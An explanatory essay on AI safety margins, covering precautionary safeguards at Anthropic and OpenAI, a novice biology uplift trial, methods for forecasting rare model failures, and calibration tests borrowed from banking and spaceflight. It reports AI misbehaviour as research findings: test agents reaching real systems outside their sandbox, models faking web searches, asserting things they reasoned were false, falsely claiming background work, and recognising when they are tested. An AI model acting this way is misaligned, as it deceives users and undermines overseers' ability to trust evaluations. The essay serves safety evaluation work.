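In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. These safeguards are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires these stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic said it did not know whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

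Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing early because it saw a growing risk that one of its next models would reach the threshold. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the safeguards. Launching them early also gave staff time to test and improve them. The company said it might loosen the safeguards if it later found that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

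OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code. In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but applied the "High" safeguards anyway. It also describes test results as only a lower bound on ability. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI soon treated its next reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, the same way.

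The logic is similar to that of a fuel reserve. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, H the expected harm if it has and there are no safeguards, e the share of that harm the safeguards prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

p × e × H > C

Suppose the harm would be 200 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. The developer should then apply them whenever the chance that a model has reached the threshold is above 1%. If it applied them to 100 models that each had a 2% chance, they would turn out to have been unnecessary for about 98. A long run of unneeded precautions would therefore not show that the developer had judged the risk badly.

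The burden of safeguards can still be too great, and part of it falls on legitimate users. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It reports that they need a moderate amount of extra computing and may occasionally block legitimate questions. Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless conversations if harmful ones are very rare. If one biology conversation in 100,000 has a harmful purpose, a classifier that blocks 95% of harmful conversations and 0.5% of the others will block more than 500 harmless conversations for each harmful one it blocks.

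Anthropic limited this drawback by aiming the classifiers at extended help with weapons work, not at single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also gives some users access to models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. OpenAI's safeguards apparently covered more requests. According to Fortune, ChatGPT agent was to refuse prompts that might be intended to help someone make a bioweapon, and other systems flagged suspicious requests for experts to review. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, but leaves open whether the company's safeguards can prevent misuse and still support beneficial work.

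### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's biology threshold is about what a novice could do with the model's help, which researchers can test directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

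The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Both rates were well below what people had expected.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
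|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, a result as low as 4 in 77 would have happened less than once in a million trials. The forecast for the group without AI was more consistent with the result, since a true rate of 12% would give five or fewer completions about 9% of the time. The forecasters underestimated how hard the work was and probably overestimated how much AI would help, though beginners found one task, growing cells, much easier than expected.

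Too few people finished for the trial to measure the effect of AI precisely. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is inside that interval. The trial is strong evidence against their forecast of how many people with AI would finish, but much weaker evidence against their view of how much AI helps.

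There were signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

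This suggests that AI models available in mid-2025 gave the average novice modest help at most. The result is relevant to Anthropic's decision because Opus 4 was one of those models, although the trial ended three months after its release. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent isn't among the models that Hong and colleagues name. Their result doesn't make either precaution unreasonable, because the interval allows for AI to more than double a novice's chance of success, and the companies had to decide before the result was available.

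The trial can't show how much AI would help experts, who are better placed to spot wrong answers and ask useful follow-up questions. It also can't show much about more practised AI users, because four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. However, those who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells. Later models may also make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

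The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to connect the steps into one project. The completion rates could therefore be too high for a novice working alone. They could also be too low for a skilled person with a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

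### Tests that reached real systems

Precautionary classification covers what people might do with a model after release, but testing a model can also cause harm. In 2026, AI agents that several developers were testing reached real computer systems outside the tests. The developers were not cautious enough when they assumed that the tests were isolated.

The error is easy to miss because other parts of the same tests were cautious. To find the most a model can do, testers may switch off its safeguards and give it tools and many attempts. This makes them less likely to underestimate the model's ability, but it also makes the test more dangerous, because there may be little else to stop the model if the isolation fails.

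The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching an outside system, a developer who does 100 runs will probably not see this happen. Over 10,000 independent runs, the chance of it happening at least once is 63%.

Developers can also be surprised by models they use internally. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of a model built to work autonomously for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The limits on use and the monitoring gave OpenAI some margin for the tests' failure.

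### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Developers may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions. A failure that happens once in a million answers will probably not show up in the test, but will happen constantly after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurred. It works like this:

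1. The testers choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance, and collect questions like those people will ask after release.
2. For each question, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that a single answer will show the behaviour. They can do this by asking the question many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce particular words.
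3. They rank the questions by p. The highest value among 1,000 questions is a rough estimate of the level that one question in 1,000 reaches.
4. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
5. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of questions they expect after release.

The line is

−ln(−ln p) = c + d ln n

where p is the elicitation probability that one question in n reaches, and c and d come from the fit. The straight line is an assumption, based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with floods and other rare extremes.

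Suppose the test shows that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is two thirds (from −6 to −4).

| Number of questions | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest question |
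|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

If people ask 100,000 such questions once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer to any of them, including the less risky ones, is about 10%. A tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would miss the behaviour more than 99.9% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using 100 to 1,000 questions as the test and up to 90,000 others as the simulated deployment. For the riskiest question, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor in the thousands on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, even these misses were usually small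 in absolute terms.

Those results measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled many full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. When a deployment question had an elicitation probability above one half but no test question did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

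The forecasts tended to err on the side of caution, with only 34% too low instead of about half. When the researchers forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions, 24% of the forecasts were too low. In another application, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew the further ahead the researchers forecast.

A simpler method, which assumes that the scores of all the questions follow a bell curve, erred in the opposite direction. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time for the dangerous topics and about 90% of the time for the multiple-choice questions. Both methods started from the same test results, so the direction of the error depended on how the analyst modelled the rare cases.

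The record is encouraging but narrow. The questions for both the test and the simulated deployment came from the same source, an AI model, whereas real users who want a harmful answer can keep changing their questions until one works. Forecasting from 1,000 questions to a billion would span six powers of ten, about twice as many as the widest gap in the experiments. The method gives no range of uncertainty, so its forecasts aren't bounds, and there is no nominal exceedance rate to compare with the results.

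### Predicted and actual misbehaviour at OpenAI

For more common failures, researchers at OpenAI have compared forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated grader checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad responses is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

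The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts distinguished common failures from rare ones well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The following table adds up the published rates, per 100,000 responses, for nine kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow.

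| Model | Categories above forecast | Categories below forecast | Total forecast | Total actual | Actual above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 2 | 182 | 233 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4 | 141 | 225 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 2 | 208 | 274 | 32% |

Actual rates were above the forecast in 18 of the 27 comparisons, below it in 8, and equal to it in one, a GPT-5.4 category. If forecasts were equally likely to err either way, at least 18 of the 26 comparisons excluding the tie would have forecasts that were too low about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because the same nine categories appear three times and a single fault in the method could affect many of them. But the forecast totals were too low for all three models.

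For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues give results for all 20 categories. The actual rate was above the forecast in 12, below it in 7 and equal to it in 1. That split would be unremarkable on its own, but all nine forecasts that missed by a factor of more than 1.5 were too low. The table shows the four largest underestimates and the two largest overestimates.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | Forecast | Actual |
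|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating something as true despite reasoning that it isn't | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The worst forecast, for what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000, but the behaviour became three times as common. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

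The researchers trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own release. The rates still differed from those in real use, even though the users' messages came from the right period. If the simulation had reproduced the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the software generating the simulated responses differed from the real service's. They say they have since fixed this, so later forecasts may be better. Tool use is harder to simulate, because the results depend on files and websites that a simulation often can't fully recreate.

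A forecaster could also assume that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. The simulation did better where a forecast is most useful, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then revised them in April 2026, after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected some errors in the figures they had compared the forecasts with. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts entirely in hindsight. This is still a much better record than most AI safety claims have, since anyone can compare each forecast with the outcome.

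The "actual rate" is also less fixed than it appears in the table. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's release than between successive models. Changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this weekly variation. How accurate a forecast looks can therefore depend on which weeks the researchers compare it with.

Real conversations have one clear advantage over ordinary safety tests, which models can often recognise. When researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour, it classified at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but about 5% of those from either real or simulated use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves with real users.

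Simulation is worse at finding very rare failures. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for severe but very rare risks. Other failures appear only when people use a model in ways that nobody thought to test. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find some of these by having reasoning models study how users respond, but it works only after the failures have happened.

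### Why a clean record is weak evidence

If nobody uses a released model to cause a catastrophe, it may be because the model was too weak to help, the safeguards worked, nobody tried, or someone was caught for an unrelated reason. A developer that adds safeguards because a model might be dangerous also removes much of the evidence of whether it was.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is dangerous. If it is, an average of ten people a year would succeed in using it to cause harm without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 95% of them. That leaves an expected 0.5 successes a year, so even if the model is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that nobody succeeds in a given year. After a year with no successes, the developer should therefore lower its estimate only from 50% to 38%. Without safeguards, a year with no successes would be almost conclusive evidence that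 the model is not dangerous, but nobody should remove them to find out.

The same problem came up with Cassini, whose navigators used less propellant than forecast partly because they were trying to save it. They could measure every burn, but much AI misuse leaves no comparable record because the person responsible has reason to hide it. If a developer has a 10% chance of detecting each case of misuse, it has about a 5% chance of detecting none of 28 cases. Better detection would raise the number of known cases even if the true number stayed the same.

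OpenAI's comparison of forecasts and outcomes has a milder version of this problem. The same kind of automated grader scored both, so any failure it couldn't detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. The data also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, people who use the models through their own software, and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning serious harm would probably choose one of those options, so the rates are better evidence about ordinary use than about determined attackers.

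Records of blocked requests help a little, because they show that people are asking for dangerous information, but they don't show whether those people could have used it. The users whom Anthropic exempts from its classifiers aren't a fair comparison group, because a company has good reason to exempt people it trusts.

The trial by Hong and colleagues avoided most of these problems. The models had no safety classifiers, and researchers assigned access to them at random and checked the work without knowing which group it came from. But the trial took eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, the developers had released newer models.

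## How to test whether a margin is calibrated

Anyone can check a bound that comes with a number and a date, as long as they settle the rules before the results come in:

1. Define the quantity, the way to measure it, and the nominal rate of exceedances.
2. Record the bound before anyone can know the outcome.
3. List every case the bound covers, and keep the cancelled and failed ones on the list.
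4. Measure realised use in the same way each time.
5. Count the exceedances and compare the count with the nominal rate.
6. Look at how large the exceedances are and whether they bunch together.

Small details in the definition can change the count. The *Cassini Final Mission Report 2018* lists a burn in October 2003 with a 95% bound of 2.018 m/s. The navigators asked for 2.000 m/s and the engine delivered 2.022, so the burn exceeded its bound only if "use" means the delivered amount. Another burn, in April 2012, matched its bound to four decimal places, so the count also depends on how ties are treated. People who make these decisions after seeing the results can shift the count in the direction they prefer.

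### Kupiec's test

The usual way to judge a count comes from Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995). Suppose use exceeds a bound x times in N cases, and the nominal rate is p. The test compares how probable that record is if the true rate is p with how probable it is at the rate that fits best, which is x/N:

LR = −2 ln [ (1 − p)^(N−x) p^x / ( (1 − x/N)^(N−x) (x/N)^x ) ]

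The statistic is zero when the count matches the nominal rate, and it grows as the count moves away in either direction. With enough cases, a calibrated bound gives a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual cut-off.

Of Cassini's 488 manoeuvres, 44 exceeded a bound that nominally 5% should exceed. With a calibrated bound, about 24 would have done so, and any count from 16 to 34 would have passed the test. The best-fitting rate is 9.0%. The record is more than 800 times as probable at that rate as at 5%, which gives a statistic of 13.5. A calibrated bound would give a value at least that high about once in 4,000 records.

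Leaving out the 129 cancelled burns would raise the statistic to about 29, which is why they belong on the list.

### Burns that are not independent

Kupiec's formula treats burns as independent, but neighbouring burns share the same flyby error, and many burns rest on the same assumptions. When exceedances cluster, their count varies more between records than the formula allows, so the result of 13.5 overstates the evidence.

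One remedy is to group the burns by encounter and check whether each group contains at least one exceedance. This gives 163 groups of about three burns each. If the burns were independent and the bounds calibrated, about 23 groups would contain an exceedance, but 40 did, and the statistic is still about 12. Dependence within the groups cannot explain the excess. However the burns in a group are related, calibrated bounds would produce exceedances in at most 24 groups on average, which still gives a statistic of about 10.

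Grouping does not remove dependence between encounters. A simple check is to see how often one exceedance directly follows another. This happened four times in Cassini's record, which is what independent exceedances at a 9% rate would produce. Over longer stretches they did bunch together. Between April 2009 and November 2012 there were 20 in 144 burns. The rest of the mission had 24 in 344, or 7%, and a statistic of 2.5, which passes. (Anyone can find a bad stretch by looking for one afterwards, so this is a hint about where to investigate and not a separate test.)

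The most important pattern in this record is that exceedances were three times as common after a cancelled burn. A check for back-to-back exceedances would also have missed this. Testers need to know enough about the work to guess which cases might exceed the margin together.

Forecasters could avoid part of the problem by also stating a bound on the total for each encounter, since that total barely changes when navigators move a correction from one burn to the next.

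### How many cases a test needs

A bound that has never been exceeded may be too cautious, or the record may just be short. If a 95% bound is calibrated, the chance of no exceedances in N independent cases is 0.95^N, which falls below 5% at N = 59. The table gives the smallest number of cases that would justify calling a bound too cautious by that standard.

| Bound | Cases needed with no exceedance | Cases needed with one exceedance |
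|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 97.5% | 119 | 188 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Kupiec's test appears to need fewer cases, but its cut-off of 3.84 is an approximation that works badly when the expected number of exceedances is one or two. With no exceedances, the formula reduces to −2N ln(1 − p), according to documentation from the software company MathWorks. At a nominal 5%, this passes the cut-off after only 38 cases, yet a calibrated bound has about a 14% chance of no exceedances in 38 cases. With short records it is therefore better to calculate the probability directly.

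Detecting a moderate error takes still more cases. If the true exceedance rate of a 95% bound is 10%, Kupiec's test needs roughly 200 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting the error, and about 400 if the true rate is 2.5%. Few engineering projects will ever produce that many, which is one reason arguments about their margins last so long.

### Scoring the size of the error

Useless bounds can pass a test that only counts exceedances. If a planner sets an absurdly high bound 19 times out of 20 and a bound of zero the other time, 5% of the bounds will be exceeded, which is exactly the right rate for a 95% bound.

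*Quantile loss* is harder to fool. For a 95% bound it charges 0.95 for each unit by which use exceeds the bound and 0.05 for each unit left over. On average, the true 95th percentile gives the lowest possible loss. (The 19-to-1 ratio is the cost ratio at which the newsvendor rule tells a planner to cover 95% of cases.)

Suppose four projects use 90, 100, 110 and 180 units, and three planners each give one 95% bound for all of them.

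| Bound | Exceedances | Loss from leftovers | Loss from shortage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| 190 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 400 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 56 |

The second and third planners do equally well on the exceedance count, but judged by the loss, the third was nearly as far off as the first, in the opposite direction.

A loss is hard to interpret on its own. The loss for Cassini's 72 burns between November 2012 and March 2015 is about 1.3 m/s, nearly all from unused margin, but even perfect bounds would have left some margin unused. To learn whether the navigators could have done better, someone would have to score a different set of bounds on the same burns.

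### How banks test their bounds

Banks have the longest practice at testing whether a margin is calibrated. They report *value-at-risk* (VaR), a bound on trading losses. A bank that reports a one-day 99% VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) points out that a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR but shouldn't exceed it any more often, so exceedance rates can be compared between banks that take different amounts of risk.

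The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) turned this into a rule. Every quarter, a bank counted its exceedances over the past 250 or so trading days. Up to four put it in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The bank had to hold capital equal to its VaR times a multiplier, which was 3 in the green zone, rose from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone, and was 4 in the red zone.

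The committee used three zones because no single cut-off works. Its figures for how often a bank would land in each zone, assuming independent days, depend on the share of days its VaR really covers:

| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (calibrated) | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

A bank with twice the permitted rate of exceedances would therefore pass almost half the time. In the yellow zone, the committee required a bank to show that its model was sound to avoid the higher multiplier. It also asked banks to explain each exceedance, because a wrongly recorded position is a worse sign than an unusually volatile day in the markets.

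Under the rule, reporting a lower VaR cut the capital a bank had to hold but also produced more exceedances. Suppose a bank's results follow a bell curve and it reports 20% less than its true VaR. It will have about eight exceedances a year, which raises its multiplier to 3.75 and cancels the saving. If it reports 30% less, it will have about 13, but the multiplier is capped at 4, so it holds 7% less capital than if it had reported its true VaR. The committee allowed supervisors to bar a bank that cheated on this scale from using its model.

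Under the rule, the only penalty for a VaR that was too high was the cost of the extra capital. A bank with no exceedances for ten years stayed in the green zone.

### Canadian caution and the 2007–2008 crisis

Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, collected daily figures for Canada's six largest commercial banks and found that the banks overstated their risk. Losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 2 of 7,354 trading days, when about 74 were expected. Kupiec's statistic is about 129. The six banks traded in the same markets, so the days weren't independent, but about 12 exceedances would be expected even in one bank's share of the record, about 1,226 days.

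Pérignon and colleagues estimate that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%. They attribute this partly to caution and partly to how the banks combined figures for different business lines, which didn't allow enough for gains in one line offsetting losses in another. The same error makes the total far too high when separate bounds for 72 burns are added together.

Part of the apparent caution may arise because banks compare VaR with the wrong profit figures. VaR covers losses on the positions a bank holds, but the profit figures often include fees and commissions. If a bank earns a steady $10 million a day in fees and reports a VaR of $50 million, its positions have to lose more than $60 million before the loss counts as an exceedance. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that a large fraction of US and international banks tested their models on such figures, and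 that this can lead them to accept faulty models. Under Basel rules that took effect in 2013, banks have to leave fees and commissions out of the test.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) provides the best evidence on what happened next, using confidential daily data from five large US banks. Before June 2007, the banks' 99% VaRs were on average about twice the level that would have given a 1% exceedance rate, and losses almost never exceeded them. After that date, losses exceeded the VaRs on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two.

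Over the two periods combined, four of the five banks passed the test, because their exceedance rates did not differ significantly from 1%. A bank with no exceedances in 900 calm days and 12 in 300 days of crisis would have a rate of exactly 1% over the 1,200 days, although its bound was wrong in both periods. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, reports an average of 0.62 exceedances a quarter for 15 large banks from 2002 to 2012, and a calibrated VaR would give about 0.63. That average covers some of the calmest and some of the most volatile markets in decades, so it is poor evidence that the banks were calibrated in either.

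O'Brien and Szerszen used two tests for clustering. One measures whether an exceedance on one day makes another more likely the next day, and the other uses the number of days between exceedances. Over the whole record, the exceedances at every bank were too clustered to be independent.

The exceedances clustered because VaR rose more slowly than losses. Most of the banks applied past market movements, covering about three years on average, to their current positions and used the loss on a very bad day in the results as their VaR. A volatile month is only a small part of three years of data, so it took time to raise VaR. O'Brien and Szerszen tried a model that uses only a bank's own past profits and losses and raises its forecast right after a large gain or loss. It was more accurate in both periods, although in the crisis it too had more exceedances than it should have.

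Canadian banks seem to have come through the change better. In a student research paper, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng count 47 exceedances in 4,340 trading days at the five largest banks during the crisis years, with 43 expected. Results differed from bank to bank. The banks' earlier caution may have absorbed some of the shock. If an auditor had made them lower their VaRs in 2006 to match their record up to then, they would have lost that extra margin just before they needed it.

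### A register of AI forecasts

AI developers could build up a record like this by depositing dated, numerical bounds with an outside body, which would later measure the outcomes and publish the score. METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 97.5% bound with a date attached, already has most of what an entry needs. These are invented examples of entries for four kinds of quantity:

| Quantity | Example of a 95% bound | What could spoil the measurement |
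|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | On 1 April, the developer's best model will have a 50% horizon below 30 hours | The tests run out of hard tasks |
| Safeguard failures | Hired attackers with 40 hours each will succeed in fewer than 2% of assigned tasks | One attacker shares a method with the rest |
| Frequency of a behaviour | The model will claim work it hasn't done in fewer than 50 of 100,000 responses | The automated grader misses cases |
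| Computing power | No training run this year will use more than five times the computing of the last one | The developer splits one run into several |

Computing power is the closest of these to propellant, since a developer can log its use directly. A registered bound on computing would also help with the other forecasts, because it would let outsiders check whether there was no especially large increase in computing, as METR's bound assumed.

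For time horizons, the outside body would first have to confirm that the test can detect a model that exceeds the bound. METR examined this by scoring an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that looked faulty. METR's bound of 13 hours 25 minutes lies between the two, so it isn't clear that the test could have shown a model exceeding it.

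A register would fill slowly. A developer that states one 97.5% bound every six months needs about 60 years to reach the 119 cases in the table. If six developers each state four 95% bounds every quarter, they produce 96 cases a year. But a breakthrough that spreads quickly could push all six past the same kind of bound at once. Counting each kind of bound only once a quarter for this reason leaves 16 cases a year, and reaching 59 would take nearly four years.

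Developers can test calibration faster by stating a median and an 80% bound alongside the 95% one. If five medians in a row turn out too low, something is probably wrong, because a calibrated forecaster would see that only one time in 32. The median and 80% bound don't directly test the extreme cases that a safety case depends on, but there is little reason to trust a forecaster's 97.5th percentile if they can't get the median right.

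The Basle rule for setting the zones also works for other sample sizes. For 20 independent 95% bounds, the yellow zone would start at three exceedances and the red zone at six. A developer in the yellow zone could have to leave a wider gap below the capability threshold in its next safety case unless it showed that its forecasts were sound.

The committee allowed one exception to its penalties, under "the most extraordinary circumstances". If markets changed abruptly, ten exceedances might all have the same cause, and supervisors could respond less harshly. Anyone designing an AI register should be wary of copying this exception. When every developer's model improves faster than forecast in the same quarter, the shared cause makes the misses weaker evidence about each forecaster's skill, but every developer's safety margin still shrinks at once.

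Developers would have reasons to enter very high bounds in the register, so that they are never exceeded, or low ones, so that a model looks safely short of a threshold. Publishing the quantile loss would discourage very high bounds. The outside body should also choose which quantities to bound, because a developer that picks its own can dilute its exceedance rate by adding a dozen bounds that nothing could exceed.

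### What the outside body would need to see

The arrangements between OpenAI and its outside evaluator, METR, fell well short of this in METR's November 2025 evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the forecast, so readers can't judge those assumptions for themselves.

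A register could work with some confidentiality. The body running it could keep a bound sealed until its date arrived, provided it had the right to publish, without anyone's approval, the definition, the bound, the date of the deposit and the outcome. None of these would reveal how a developer trains its models.

Measuring the outcomes would require more access than most customers have. To measure time horizons, the body needs to test models with their safeguards off, including models the developer uses only internally. To measure how often behaviours occur, it needs a random sample of real conversations with personal details removed, and human graders should check some of them for failures that an automated grader misses. It also needs data centre records to check computing use.

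METR wrote that it hoped to work with developers to assess future risks using their development plans, and to set up systems that would catch breaks in the trend early. A register would suit that purpose, because a result that exceeds an 80% bound gives an early warning that someone has already agreed to look for.

### Models and safeguards that change

A developer may replace a model halfway through the period a bound covers, or cancel it before release. An entry about that specific model then has no result, just as operators who switch off a satellite never learn how long it would have lasted. Dropping such entries would bias the record, since a developer might withdraw a model because it had behaved worse than forecast. It would be better for the bound to cover the most capable model the developer has on a given date, released or not. A bound on how often a behaviour occurs could apply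 to the service people use, whichever model runs it.

Test suites change too, and a new suite can raise the measured horizon of an unchanged model, as METR's did for GPT-5. The body should keep the old tasks and run new models on both sets for a while. Each entry should specify which set decides the result, how many attempts and how much computing the model gets, and whether cheating counts as success.

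A model with safeguards needs two entries, because safeguards can keep people from using everything the model is able to do. One entry would give a bound on the model's ability with safeguards off, and the other a bound on the failure rate with them on. If the developer strengthens the safeguards after an early warning, the observed failure rate will look better than the forecast. To check the original forecast, the testers could keep a copy of the original safeguards and run the same attacks against it.

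Attempts to defeat safeguards are also rarely independent. If 299 independent attempts all failed, that would support the claim that the safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. But 299 variations on one bad idea are closer to a single attempt, and once somebody finds a method that works, others can repeat it. A bound on the hours of skilled work needed to find the first working method would probably be a better measure of the danger than the percentage of attempts that succeed.

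### What only precursors can test

Confirming that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in ten million would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, by the standard used for the 59 and 299 cases. A register can therefore be used to check only the smaller claims that this one depends on.

Suppose a safety case argues that a determined group has a 1 in 100 chance each year of getting past the safeguards, that the model's help would then be good enough 1 time in 100, and that the group would complete everything else 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a claimed risk of 1 in 10 million per year. Hired attackers can test the first number without waiting for a disaster, and a laboratory trial like the one with novices can test part of the second, at least for harmless stand-ins. If the safeguards fail 1 time in 10, the claimed risk is ten times too low.

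The third number would remain a judgement, because nobody can ethically run the experiment and the few historical cases involved different tools. Multiplying the numbers may also understate the risk, because a group skilled enough to get past the safeguards is also more likely to complete the rest of the work. The true probability could therefore be well above one in ten million, even if data from the register confirmed every measurable number in the calculation.
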